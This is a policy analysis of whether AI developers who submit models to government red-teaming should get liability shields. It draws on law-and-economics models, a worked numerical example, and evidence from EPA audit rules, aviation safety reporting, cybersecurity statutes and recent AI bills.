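Regulators often offer a lower penalty to offenders who come forward. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the standard argument for this, using a model in which offenders already know what they have done. Suppose a polluter has a one-in-four chance of being caught and fined $4 million, so it expects to pay $1 million on average. If the government offers a fine of slightly under $1 million to anyone who confesses, the polluter will confess and avoid the risk of the larger fine. The prospect of punishment still deters it almost as much as before, and the government saves the cost of finding it.

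The discount for polluters that report their own violations is smaller than it looks. They still pay roughly what they expected to pay by keeping quiet, so they aren't rewarded for polluting. A liability shield that lets a developer off altogether is much more generous.

In *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, Innes (1999) added clean-up to the model. Companies that don't report clean up only when the authorities catch them, so the damage can continue in the meantime. Encouraging them to report gets the clean-up done. Early repair matters even more for AI flaws, because a fix is worth most before any criminal has discovered how to exploit the flaw.

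Pfaff and Sanchirico recommended charging more to firms that had not investigated, so that firms would expect to pay for the full harm whether or not they looked. Because regulators usually can't see how hard a firm looked, Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested three signs of effort that regulators could use instead.

One sign of whether a firm investigated is how the violation came to light. Suppose the regulator detects 30% of violations at firms that investigated, and 70% of the detected violations come to light through a revealing internal document. At firms that did not investigate, it detects 15%, and only 20% of those through a document. If it fines a firm one and a third times the harm when there is a document and eight times the harm when there isn't, the expected fine equals the harm for both kinds of firm. (The paper prints "one-third" for the smaller fine, but its sums work only with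 one and a third.) The document lowers the fine, even though it proves the violation, because it is also a sign that the firm looked. A CAISI report in a developer's files could count in the developer's favour for the same reason.

Another sign is that the firm reported the problem itself. But a firm might admit to small violations to distract the regulator from large ones. Government red-teamers find the flaws themselves, which makes this harder, though a developer could still steer them towards its safer products.

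They called the last option *inverse negligence*, under which a firm pays extra for harm from a flaw it would have fixed if it had looked. In the hospital case, a developer that had kept the testers out would pay more than the usual damages if a competent tester would have found the flaw and a sensible developer would have repaired it. This punishes a company for not knowing about a flaw, whereas a plaintiff suing for negligence often has to prove that the company knew.

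These discounts deliberately don't require the firm to fix anything. The firm still expects to pay the full cost of any harm from flaws it leaves unfixed, so it already has enough reason to make worthwhile repairs. A shield that removes liability removes that reason, so it has to be conditional on repair.

Arlen and Kraakman preferred what they call a *composite* regime, in which penalties start high and fall for companies that monitor and report, but never to zero. Even a company that did both would pay the harm divided by the chance of detection. If the harm were $10 million and the government caught half of all cases, the company would pay $20 million each time it was caught. The remaining penalty gives the company a reason to prevent wrongdoing in ways that no court could specify, such as changing how it pays its managers. Courts are better at enforcing duties they can check, such as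 recording calls.

A duty to publish findings is riskier because it could discourage testing. Polinsky and Shavell discuss the worry that requiring companies to disclose what they know about their products gives them less reason to find out. Developers might also resist government testing more if every finding were published.

### The numbers in an invented case

The following example combines these ideas, using invented numbers. A new model has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw. If nobody fixes the flaw, it has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, so an unfixed flaw causes $20 million of harm on average. Since 30% of models have the flaw, the average across all models is $6 million.

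A government test costs the developer 0.1 in staff time and always finds the flaw if there is one. The developer can then choose a thorough fix, which costs 3 and removes 80% of the risk, or a quick fix, which costs 1 and removes 30%. In the hospital case, the quick fix would be the filter, and the thorough one might be to limit help with network attacks to vetted security firms.

If the developer never knew of the flaw, it expects to pay 20% of the harm in court, because plaintiffs will often fail to prove carelessness. If it knew and did nothing, it expects to pay 90%. If it knew and made some repair, it expects to pay 50%.

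Without a test, the developer expects to pay 20% of the expected harm of 6, which is 1.2. If it tests without a shield and finds the flaw, leaving the flaw costs it 90% of 20, or 18. The quick fix costs 1 plus half of the remaining 14 of harm, for a total of 8. The thorough fix costs 3 plus half of the remaining 4, for a total of 5. The developer would choose the thorough fix, but it has to decide whether to test before it knows whether the flaw is there. Its expected cost of testing is therefore 0.1 plus 30% of 5, which is 1.6. That is more than the 1.2 it expects to pay without testing, so it declines the test, and the public loses a repair that would have been well worth making.

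The table compares this with three shields that remove all liability when the developer meets their conditions, and with a compulsory test. The total includes the cost of tests, fixes and harm, whoever pays for them.

| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's cost | Left with injured people | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | Nothing | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Voluntary test, no shield | Declines, because testing would cost it 1.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
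| Shield for a thorough fix only | Tests and fixes thoroughly | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Shield for any fix | Tests and fixes quickly | 0.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Unconditional shield | Tests and fixes nothing | 0.1 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Compulsory test, no shield | Tests and fixes thoroughly | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

If the shield covers only a thorough fix, the developer pays 0.1 for the test and has a 30% chance of paying 3 for the fix. Its expected cost is 1.0, less than the 1.2 it would face if it refused the test, so it accepts. The total cost is 2.2, made up of 0.1 for the test, 0.9 for fixes and 1.2 for the harm that still happens. If any fix earns protection, the developer chooses the one that costs 1 and expects to pay only 0.4, but much more harm still happens. If the shield has no conditions, the developer pays for the test and ignores the result. The total cost is then slightly higher than with no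 test, because the test cost money and changed nothing.

Under the strict shield, injured people get no compensation, but people at risk lose much less on average than they did without testing (1.2 against 4.8) because far fewer of them get hurt. This answers part of the complaint that a shield makes victims bear the burden of the developer's cooperation. However, a hospital whose attacker got past a thorough fix would still get no compensation.

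### Does a shield weaken the incentive to fix?

The main objection to a shield is that a company sure of its protection will not bother to fix its product. In the example, this is true of the loose shields. Without a shield, a developer that knows about the flaw prefers the thorough fix, which costs 5 in total, to the quick one, which costs 8. If the quick fix earns full protection, the thorough fix costs 3 and the quick one costs 1, so the developer chooses the worse repair. Under an unconditional shield, doing nothing is cheaper than either fix.

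The objection fails for the strict shield, which strengthens the incentive to fix flaws thoroughly. The thorough fix now costs the developer 3, while the quick one still costs 8 because it earns no protection. The developer's saving from choosing the thorough fix therefore rises from 3 to 5.

This depends on someone being able to tell the two repairs apart, and because AI repairs are hard to verify, a quick fix will sometimes pass the retest. If the developer gets only one attempt, the retest can miss most quick fixes and still work. A developer that tries the quick fix pays 1, and faces another 7 in expected damages if the testers catch it. The thorough fix costs 3, so it is cheaper once the testers catch more than about 29% of quick fixes. If the developer may try again after failing, it can pay 3 for the thorough fix instead of facing the damages, and the testers would have to catch two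 quick fixes in three. Allowing several attempts is reasonable, but it requires a better retest.

A shield also does less good if the developer would have accepted the test anyway. Suppose it already tests for other reasons, at a cost of 1.6 to itself and 2.2 in total. The strict shield leaves the total at 2.2 and only moves 0.6 of the cost from the developer to injured people. A shield for any fix is worse, because it leads a developer that was making thorough repairs to make quick ones, which raises the total from 2.2 to 4.6.

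### The weaker reward for avoiding flaws

A developer can also spend money on preventing flaws before testing, for example by keeping detailed hacking material out of a model's training data. Every shield in the example reduces the reward for this. Suppose this work cuts the chance of the flaw from 30% to 20%. Without testing, the developer would save 0.4 in expected damages. Under the strict shield, it would save only 0.3, because a flaw would cost it no more than the price of a thorough fix. The saving falls to 0.1 if any fix earns protection and to nothing if the shield is unconditional.

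The public would save much more than the developer in every case. The same improvement avoids 2.0 of harm if nobody tests, and 0.7 in harm and repairs if the developer tests and fixes thoroughly. Of the six rules, compulsory testing without a shield saves the developer the most, 0.5, because the developer still has to pay for some of the harm that gets past its repairs.

The loss under the strict shield is small compared with the gain from testing. If strong protection for repairs made developers careless about flaws, the chance of a flaw would have to rise from 30% to about 84% before the public was worse off than without tests. The shield for any fix would lose its whole advantage if that chance rose to only about 39%.

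Arlen and Kraakman noticed that a company able to escape liability by doing its duty does not pay for all the harm its activities cause, so it engages in them too much. A strict shield would give a developer good reason to fix a model before release, but it would let the developer ignore the remaining danger when deciding whether to release the model.

### When the answer changes

The case for a strict shield depends on two numbers in the example that nobody knows in real life. One is the share of the harm that a developer expects to pay for a flaw it never knew about. At 20%, not testing costs the developer 1.2, which is less than testing costs without a shield (1.6) but more than it costs with a strict one (1.0). At 30%, not testing would cost 1.8, and the developer would test even without a shield. At 15%, not testing would cost only 0.9, and the developer would not test even with the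 strict shield. A shield for any fix would lead it to test, and the total of 4.6 would still be better than with no test.

The strict shield therefore improves matters only if the share is between about 17% and 27%. That range is narrow, and a legislature would have to guess whether developers fall within it. Recent suits over chatbots may be pushing the share up, which would weaken the case for a shield.

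The result also depends on the price of a thorough fix. If it cost 4 instead of 3, testing under the strict shield would cost the developer 1.3, and the developer would again prefer not to test. The public would still be better off with the test, because the total cost would be 2.5 with it and 6 without it. A real developer might have to delay a product launch to repair a serious flaw, and the lost sales could easily exceed the legal risk. Freedom from lawsuits may therefore not be a big enough reward for making expensive repairs.

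Making it more expensive for a developer not to know about its flaws, as Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed, would lead it to test thoroughly and make the same repairs without a shield. In the example, raising the developer's share for unknown flaws to 30% lowers the total to 2.2, leaves injured people bearing only 0.6, and keeps the reward for avoiding flaws at 0.5. Everyone except the developer does at least as well as under the strict shield. This would be difficult in practice because plaintiffs would still have to prove what a test would have found.

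A smaller shield could also persuade a developer to accept testing. Suppose a developer that made a thorough fix still had to pay 15% of any harm that followed. Testing would cost it 1.18, just under the 1.2 it expects to pay if it stays ignorant, so it would accept. This applies Kaplow and Shavell's discount to AI testing, since the developer pays about what it would have paid by keeping quiet. It also follows Arlen and Kraakman's advice to leave some liability in place, and it gives injured people some compensation.

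### Reputation, insurance and uncertainty

The example leaves out reputation, which can make a developer more or less willing to accept testing. If refusing the testers would cost it more than 0.4 in lost customers or goodwill, it would accept the test without a shield. But a finding that leaked or appeared in a system card could drive customers away, which would raise the cost of testing under any liability rule.

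Bajtelsmit and Thistle showed that insurance can also remove the incentive to learn about a risk. In their model, a company that stays ignorant can insure itself at a price based on the average danger. If it finds out more, it may learn that it is one of the dangerous companies and face higher costs, so companies that dislike risk may prefer not to know. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research showing that American doctors rarely pay malpractice claims out of their own pockets, and that outside company directors had to pay personally because of lawsuits in only 13 cases in 25 years. Insurers do raise prices after bad years, so some incentive to be careful remains.

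The example also assumes the developer knows exactly how courts will treat it. In practice it would have to guess, and Arlen and Kraakman warn that uncertainty about a legal duty can lead companies to do too much or too little, even if courts apply the duty correctly on average. But they argue that a badly drafted duty to monitor will usually still produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none.

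### Harm larger than the company can pay

For the worst AI risks, the most important assumption is that the developer can pay for the harm. Suppose the flaw now has a one in 50,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The average harm from a flawed model is still $20 million, so society has just as much reason to test. But suppose the company would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion. If the harm occurred, it would lose that amount whether or not it had known about the flaw or repaired it. Staying ignorant now costs it only $0.3 million on average.

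Neither shield that requires a fix would lead this developer to test. It expects to lose 0.3 if it doesn't test, compared with 1.0 if it tests under the strict shield and 0.4 under the shield for any fix. It would accept only the unconditional shield, which lowers its expected loss to 0.1, and then it would fix nothing. Shields appeal to companies by reducing their expected liability, and this developer expects little. Compulsory testing wouldn't be enough either, because a developer that found the flaw would expect to lose 1.0 by leaving it and 3.2 by fixing it thoroughly. The repair would have to be compulsory too.

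Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, starts from the same problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* but wants to solve it with more liability. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. In the magazine Noema, he gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company, which would then have no financial reason to avoid further harm.

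Weil's answer is to collect the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller accidents that came close to being large ones. His aim in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* is for AI companies to expect to pay out roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. In the trillion-dollar example, a flawed model causes $20 million of harm on average and the company expects to pay $1 million, which leaves a shortfall of $19 million. Suppose the same flaw has a one-in-ten chance of first letting a criminal attack a single hospital. If a court were certain to add $190 million in punitive damages to the hospital's $20 million, that would make up the shortfall. Not testing would then cost the developer $6.6 million, while testing with a thorough fix would cost about $2.3 million, so it would test even without a shield. Weil's actual formula is more complicated.

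Weil also wants strict liability. He argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current American law falls short because it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. By February 2026 he had added compulsory insurance that would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk he was giving.

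A liability shield would work against Weil's proposal, because it would reduce damages in the cases he wants to use. The conflict is greatest with a loose shield, under which a developer could add a filter and owe the hospital nothing whether or not an attack happened, so it would never face the $190 million. A strict shield would interfere less, since a developer that skipped the thorough fix would still owe full damages. But a developer that made the fix would have no reason to consider the fifth of the risk that remains, and when the possible harm is $1 trillion, that remaining risk may be a reason not to release the model. A legislature that accepted Weil's argument could let the shield reduce ordinary compensation but not punitive damages, though the shield would then benefit companies less.

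Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, writing in Lawfare, give liability a smaller role, seeing tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability has the advantage of addressing the core problem directly. An older paper by Shavell, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two approaches by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. AI companies know their models better than officials do, which favours liability, but they could not pay for a catastrophe, which favours regulation. Government red-teaming weakens the argument for liability a little, because officials learn some of what only the companies used to know.

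Weil agreed with a commenter under the same LessWrong post that liability could push companies to eliminate small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. The hospital developer's filter might do this if it stopped clumsy criminals but not a skilled state attacker. Weil would therefore base punitive damages mainly on how closely the small harm and the large risk are linked, so that a company gains most from precautions that reduce both. Someone would have to estimate that link for each accident, which sounds very hard.

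In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he also accepted that liability cannot deal with a race between companies. If one laboratory's progress makes its rivals hurry and take less care, a court could not sensibly hold that laboratory liable for the accidents that follow. Liability also handles uninsurable risks badly when they are unlikely to cause a smaller accident first, because courts then have no earlier case in which to award the damages. Testing can help with these risks because red-teamers can find a dangerous capability before anyone uses it. But a developer that could not pay for the catastrophe would have little financial reason to act on the finding, with or without a shield.

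## What happened when other industries were given similar protection?

Where companies had to meet conditions to earn leniency, the results were modestly good, mostly among companies that were already behaving well. The one broad study of complete immunity links it to more pollution. Nearly all the useful data come from American environmental law. Aviation has a much-admired reporting system, but nobody has properly measured its effects, and researchers have barely studied the cybersecurity laws.

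### What the EPA offers

In the early 1990s, companies complained that regulators were using the companies' own pollution audits against them, as Colorado had done with Coors. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded in 1995 with its Audit Policy, which it revised in 2000. The policy divides a fine into two parts. The *economic benefit* is what the company saved by breaking the rule, such as the price of a filter it never bought, and the *gravity* part is additional punishment. A company that meets nine conditions pays none of the gravity part, though EPA can still collect the economic benefit.

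The company must have found the violation through a regular audit or compliance system rather than through legally required monitoring. It must report the violation in writing within 21 days, before EPA or anyone else would probably have found it. It normally has 60 days from discovery to correct the problem, and must also prevent a recurrence and cooperate with EPA. The policy excludes repeat violations, breaches of existing orders, and anything that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger. If a company meets every condition except the regular audit, EPA waives 75% of the gravity part of the penalty.

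The Audit Policy is only guidance, so a company cannot sue to enforce it, and it does not stop injured people from suing. It would not have helped the developer in the hospital case, because the government found the flaw and serious harm followed. A shield for government findings would therefore protect companies in cases that EPA decided to leave out.

Companies have used EPA's policy widely. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and by 2020 the total was nearly 28,000 facilities. According to EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication quoting EPA, the agency refused relief because of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times in 25 years. One refusal followed a release that forced a community to evacuate, and another followed an employee's death. EPA may have read the exclusion for serious harm narrowly, and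 companies may also have rarely disclosed serious violations.

### Mostly paperwork

EPA presented the number of disclosures as evidence of success. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, looked at what companies had disclosed. They coded the files of 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999 and compared the cases' roughly 3,400 violations with those EPA found through ordinary enforcement over the same years.

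Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations that companies disclosed, against 17.0% of those that EPA found itself. Companies very rarely disclosed illegal emissions. Since a missing report about a dangerous chemical can matter more than a slow leak, Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the fines EPA proposed before any discount. These averaged $5,674 per violation in the disclosed cases and $17,800 in the cases that EPA handled in its own administrative proceedings. Even within the same section of the same law, disclosed violations usually drew smaller fines.

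The totals could mislead because a single company could account for most of the violations. In 1998 an EPA newsletter highlighted 600 violations that companies had disclosed. Of these, 511 came from the telephone company GTE, which had failed to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. EPA waived $2.38 million in penalties and required GTE to repay only its economic benefit of $52,264.

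Pfaff and Sanchirico think the structure of the discount may explain this pattern. Suppose a violation carries a fine of $100,000 and EPA has a 20% chance of finding it. A company that keeps quiet expects to pay $20,000. If 98% of the fine is gravity, as it was for GTE, confessing costs $2,000. But if half the fine is the money the company saved by not treating its waste water, confessing costs $50,000, so it will keep quiet. At a 20% risk of detection, confessing saves money only if gravity makes up more than 80% of the fine, however large the fine is. That is most likely for paperwork violations, because skipping a form saves very little money.

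Another possible reason is fear of lawsuits. A company that has corrected and disclosed a reporting failure generally has little to fear from private plaintiffs, whereas one that admits to illegal discharges into a river may be helping its neighbours to sue. Companies may also have used small confessions as a distraction, or found small violations cheaper to detect. The data were not enough to separate these explanations, so the study does not show that fear of lawsuits kept serious problems hidden, although supporters of an AI shield worry about this effect.

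*Corporate self policing and the environment* found the same skew when it compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had been caught without disclosing. The disclosers were larger and tended to disclose reporting failures rather than the more serious emissions and permit violations.

### Did the companies that disclosed become cleaner?

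A policy that mostly brings in reports of paperwork violations could still do some good, because a company that sets up an audit to find missing forms may also notice a corroding tank. Toffel and Short (2008) tested this in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, using facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with facilities in the same industry that had not disclosed any but had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement in each of the two previous years. The matched sample contained 19,986 facilities.

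"One-time releases" are emissions outside normal operations, such as those from a ruptured tank. Among facilities that had to report toxic releases, these fell by 20% after a facility disclosed, relative to the matched facilities. That is about 0.35 fewer a year, from an average of 1.7. Inspections of the disclosing facilities fell by 17%.

Toffel and Short then split the sample by past behaviour. Among facilities with no recent violations or enforcement actions, disclosers had 23% fewer accidental releases than similar facilities that had not disclosed. Among facilities with worse records, disclosers had 7% fewer, a difference that could easily have been chance. Regulators also seem to have distinguished between the two groups, cutting inspections by 23% for disclosers with clean records but not detectably for the others.

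The matching makes this the most convincing evidence that conditional leniency goes with real improvement, but it doesn't show that leniency caused the improvement. A new plant manager who cared about safety might have started the audits, disclosed the old violations and replaced the tanks, in which case the policy would deserve little credit. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) again found that disclosers improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators shifted enforcement away from them.

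Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, studied hazardous waste and found less favorable results for the federal policy. She followed about 9,500 large facilities from 1992 to 2001, before and after the policy began. Inspectors can only record violations at the places they visit, and they tend to visit those they already suspect, so she estimated the chance of an inspection and the chance of a violation together. The federal policy had no significant overall effect on violations. They rose in the EPA region run from Denver, fell in the one run from San Francisco and did not clearly change in the others.

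State laws seemed to matter more. The table gives her estimates for a typical facility as each protection is added to the ones above it. *Privilege* keeps a company's audit documents from regulators and courts, *immunity* waives penalties for violations an audit uncovers, and a *self-policing policy* rewards disclosure, generally without requiring an audit.

| Protections in force | Chance of inspection | Chance of violation |
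|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 21% |
| Federal Audit Policy | 31% | 18% |
| Plus state privilege | 28% | 15% |
| Plus state immunity | 32% | 16% |
| Plus a state self-policing policy | 22% | 12% |

The three-point drop associated with the federal policy is an estimate from a model in which most of the policy's separate effects were indistinguishable from zero. Stafford counted a facility as a violator whether it had mislabelled a drum or dumped its contents, so the figures don't measure severity. She concluded that there was little basis for saying that these policies had made compliance worse.

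The studies disagree about who benefits and why companies disclose. Stafford's later paper, *Should you turn yourself in?*, found that disclosers of hazardous-waste violations faced fewer inspections afterwards, but that facilities with good records gained less than those with poor ones. Toffel and Short found the reverse for air pollution. Stafford's paper also found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose, and separate work by Short and Toffel supports this. Most of this evidence therefore suggests that companies disclose more when a regulator is already watching them, but *Corporate self policing and the environment* found no sign that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure.

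### Privilege against immunity

By the early 2000s, 26 states had gone further than EPA by passing laws that granted audit privilege, immunity from penalties or both. EPA objected to "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take back regulatory powers from states that passed such laws. These laws are the closest thing to an experiment with different kinds of shield, because privilege works much like an evidence bar, while immunity removes the penalty for the violation itself.

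*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compared toxic emissions across 93 industries in all 50 states from 1989 to 2003, before and after the laws changed. It adjusted for lasting differences between industries and states, national trends, and factors such as industry size. Privilege was associated with emissions about 15.7% lower, and complete immunity with emissions about 11.7% higher. After adjustment for how one year's emissions carry over into the next, the differences shrank to 8.1% lower and 4.5% higher. More limited leniency on the EPA model seemed to reduce pollution when states offered it only to small businesses, with weaker results when they offered it to everyone.

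Their explanation matches the theory. Privilege and immunity both encourage companies to investigate. But privilege usually lapses if companies don't diligently correct what they find, while immunity reduces the penalty for a violation, so companies take less care to avoid one. State immunity laws also tended to require less cooperation than the EPA did.

All but two of the 22 states with immunity laws also had privilege, so in most of them the 11.7% increase from immunity came on top of the 15.7% reduction from privilege. Adding the two estimates gives roughly 4% less pollution in a state with both protections than in a state with neither. Immunity seems to have offset most of the benefit of privilege, which counts against immunity but is less alarming than a net increase in pollution. The emissions figures come from the companies' own reports. The published version, *Self-Policing Statutes*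 (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), kept both main findings, though its abstract no longer includes the claim that limited leniency reduces pollution.

### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

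The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which it still runs. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in accounts of errors and hazards. NASA's analysts sometimes phone for details. They remove the names, warn the FAA or a manufacturer about urgent dangers, and add the account to a public database. The person who reported gets a dated slip as proof.

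FAA rules bar the agency from using reports that pilots file with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in enforcement. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but a pilot who produces NASA's receipt for the report escapes a fine or suspension. To qualify, the pilot must have filed the report within ten days, committed the violation inadvertently, and had no other violation in the past five years. Accidents, crimes and conduct that shows a pilot lacks the competence to fly are not protected, and NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the names attached. The protection covers only individuals, so it gives an airline no defence if a passenger sues.

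The aviation reporting system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but cockpit warning systems, training and simulators also improved over that period, and nobody has isolated the effect of reporting. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 report in which Congress's auditors noted that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for measuring whether the system worked. The number of reports doesn't show whether it works, because a rise might mean more mistakes or more honesty about them.

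Reporting a hazard also does not ensure that anyone fixes it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Pilots had been reporting close calls with helicopters there for years, and the warnings had reached the authorities, but the helicopter route stayed open. The National Transportation Safety Board found that government data already showed more than 15,000 occasions since late 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come too near each other, 85 of them extremely close.

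Airlines have a separate scheme that looks more like the proposed shield. Under the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme, an airline that reports its own violation, stops it immediately and fixes the cause can avoid a fine. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory checks for cracks in the bodies of 46 Boeing 737s. According to the FAA, it then flew those planes 1,451 more times over the next nine days, and several turned out to have cracks. An FAA supervisor had accepted the disclosure and let the flights continue, and the matter became public only after two FAA inspectors complained. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

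The Southwest case is a single failure in a programme that has handled thousands of disclosures, but it shows why a rule has to make protection depend on what happens after the report. The programme already included that condition, but the official responsible for checking it was too close to the airline. Any testing body that needs companies to keep volunteering faces the same risk.

### Cybersecurity

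The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from being sued for sharing information about cyber threats. It also had the Department of Homeland Security build a channel, free for organisations to join, for automatically exchanging technical warnings such as the internet addresses an attacker uses. The department's inspector general reported in 2020 that fewer than one in twenty of the roughly 200 non-federal participants in 2018 had sent the government any warnings. Participants also complained that the warnings they received lacked the context they needed to act.

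In 2024 the inspector general reported that the number of warnings shared through the channel had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Much of the drop came from one federal agency that stopped contributing because of security concerns, so the figure is poor evidence about companies.

The low numbers do not prove that the legal protection failed, either. Companies share a great deal through industry groups and private contracts, which the act also covers, and they have lobbied hard to renew it. Nobody has a reliable count of private sharing before and after 2015. But the channel's low use does show that removing a legal risk does not by itself give a company a reason to spend staff time sharing information with the government. A pilot who files a report with NASA benefits personally, while a company that sent warnings to Homeland Security mostly helped strangers.

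Some states have tried a more direct shield. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses an affirmative defence against claims that their poor security caused a data breach, if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised standard, such as NIST's framework. If the criminal in the running example had also copied the hospital's records and patients sued, the hospital could use this law to defend itself by showing that it had followed the federal rules for protecting health data.

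Utah passed a similar law in 2021, with an exception closely relevant to government red-teaming. A business loses the defence if it had actual notice of a threat, did not take known steps to address it within a reasonable time, and the threat then led to the breach. Connecticut's 2021 law protects businesses from punitive damages but not from paying compensation. Florida's governor vetoed a broader bill in 2024, saying it could leave people's data less secure.

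No published study appears to have measured whether breaches became rarer in any of these states, or whether more companies adopted the standards. Either effect would be hard to measure because companies have customers in many states, and a law in Ohio covers only some of the lawsuits they face. These laws can help someone draft a shield, but they provide almost no evidence that one would work.

### What carries over to AI

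Researchers could measure the effect on pollution because pollution accidents are common. Facilities in Toffel and Short's study averaged 1.7 accidental releases a year, so a 20% fall showed up clearly across a few hundred of them. Suppose that five AI developers each had a 2% chance a year of contributing to a disaster. A shield that cut the risk by 20% would lower the expected number of disasters over 50 years from five to four, and nobody could distinguish that from chance. Evaluators would have to judge an AI shield on smaller things, such as the share of findings that a developer fixes, the time it takes, and how often the testers get through again. The testers could provide these figures if someone required them to keep records and publish the totals.

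Forgiveness was also worth having because EPA could fine a company that stayed silent and the FAA could ground a pilot. CAISI and UK AISI cannot penalise anyone. An AI developer is threatened mainly by the hospital's lawyers and state attorneys general, and that threat is weaker and slower than an inspector's visit. A shield that removed the hospital's claim would take away much of the pressure that made the bargain attractive. EPA never faced this problem because it gave up only the punishment. The company still had to pay back what it had saved by not complying, and its neighbours could still sue. Under the same bargain, the developer in the hospital case would avoid punitive damages and state penalties but still owe the $20 million.

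The tendency to disclose only minor problems should be weaker under government red-teaming, because the testers decide what to attack. A developer cannot report missing forms in place of a model that can write ransomware. It can still choose which models to submit, how close to release to submit them, and how much access to give. Pfaff and Sanchirico's calculations suggest that a company has the most reason to hide the flaws that are most expensive to fix, because a discount on legal penalties does not make up for the losses from a delayed launch.

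Guerrero and Innes's contrast between privilege and immunity probably holds for AI developers too, because forgiving violations generally lowers what a firm expects to pay for carelessness, while protecting documents lowers it much less. The size of the effect does not carry over, because factories that leak solvents differ greatly from companies that train language models. Where the possible harm far exceeds what a developer could pay, liability already gives it only a weak reason to take care, so immunity would do less damage to that incentive.

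If Toffel and Short's split between good and bad records holds for AI, a shield would mostly help developers that already test seriously to do slightly better, and would do little to reform a reckless one. They also found that regulators eased off on companies that had disclosed, a practice that should not be copied for AI. An agency with thousands of factories has to ration its inspections, and a factory that slips after a few quiet years may spill a tank. Governments have only a handful of frontier developers to test, and each new model may have a dangerous capability that the last one lacked, so a good record with one model is a poor reason to test the next less thoroughly.

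Pilots accepted NASA's reporting system once their reports went somewhere other than the agency that could ground them. AI developers already have some of that separation, since neither CAISI nor UK AISI can punish the companies it tests, but it is weakening in the United States. Developers whose findings reach a White House that has already forced one company's models offline may have the same fear pilots had in 1975. A liability shield would not ease that fear, because it protects against lawsuits but not export controls.

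## Which AI laws and proposals come close to such a shield?

Texas has the closest law in force. Since January 2026, a company sued by the attorney general under the state's AI act has had a defence if it discovered the violation through red-team testing. The hospital could still sue, and the defence applies regardless of who did the testing. The other similar measures are bills that have not passed, a Colorado defence that the legislature removed before anyone could use it, and a non-binding White House recommendation. None of them makes protection depend on government testers having reported the flaw.

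| Text | What earns protection | What the company must do | What it is protected from | What is left out | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Discovering a violation through testing, feedback or internal review | Nothing more under the defence itself, though a separate rule allows 60 days to cure | The state attorney general's penalties | Injured people's lawsuits | In force |
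| Colorado AI Act, 2024 version | Discovering and curing a violation through testing, feedback or internal review | Cure it and follow a recognised risk framework | The state attorney general's enforcement | Injured people's lawsuits | Replaced before it took effect |
| RISE Act (federal) | Publishing how the product works and where it fails | Update the documents within 30 days of a new version or a newly found failure | Lawsuits over errors when a professional uses the product for a client | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, other uses | Not enacted |
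| Illinois SB 3444 | Publishing a safety protocol and transparency report | Keep to the published terms, or use a federal or EU alternative | Liability for "critical harms" | Reckless or intentional harm, and all smaller harms | Not enacted |
| California SB 813 | A certificate from a state-approved private body | Meet that body's standards | Injury and property-damage lawsuits | Models without a valid certificate | Not enacted |
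| White House task force, 12 November | Reporting vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith | Report voluntarily | Action by federal regulators, for at least 12 months | Lawsuits, and probably developers whose models did the attacking | Recommendation only |

### Texas and Colorado

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, signed in June 2025, forbids companies to develop or release AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves or commit crimes, among other things. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could cure and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't.

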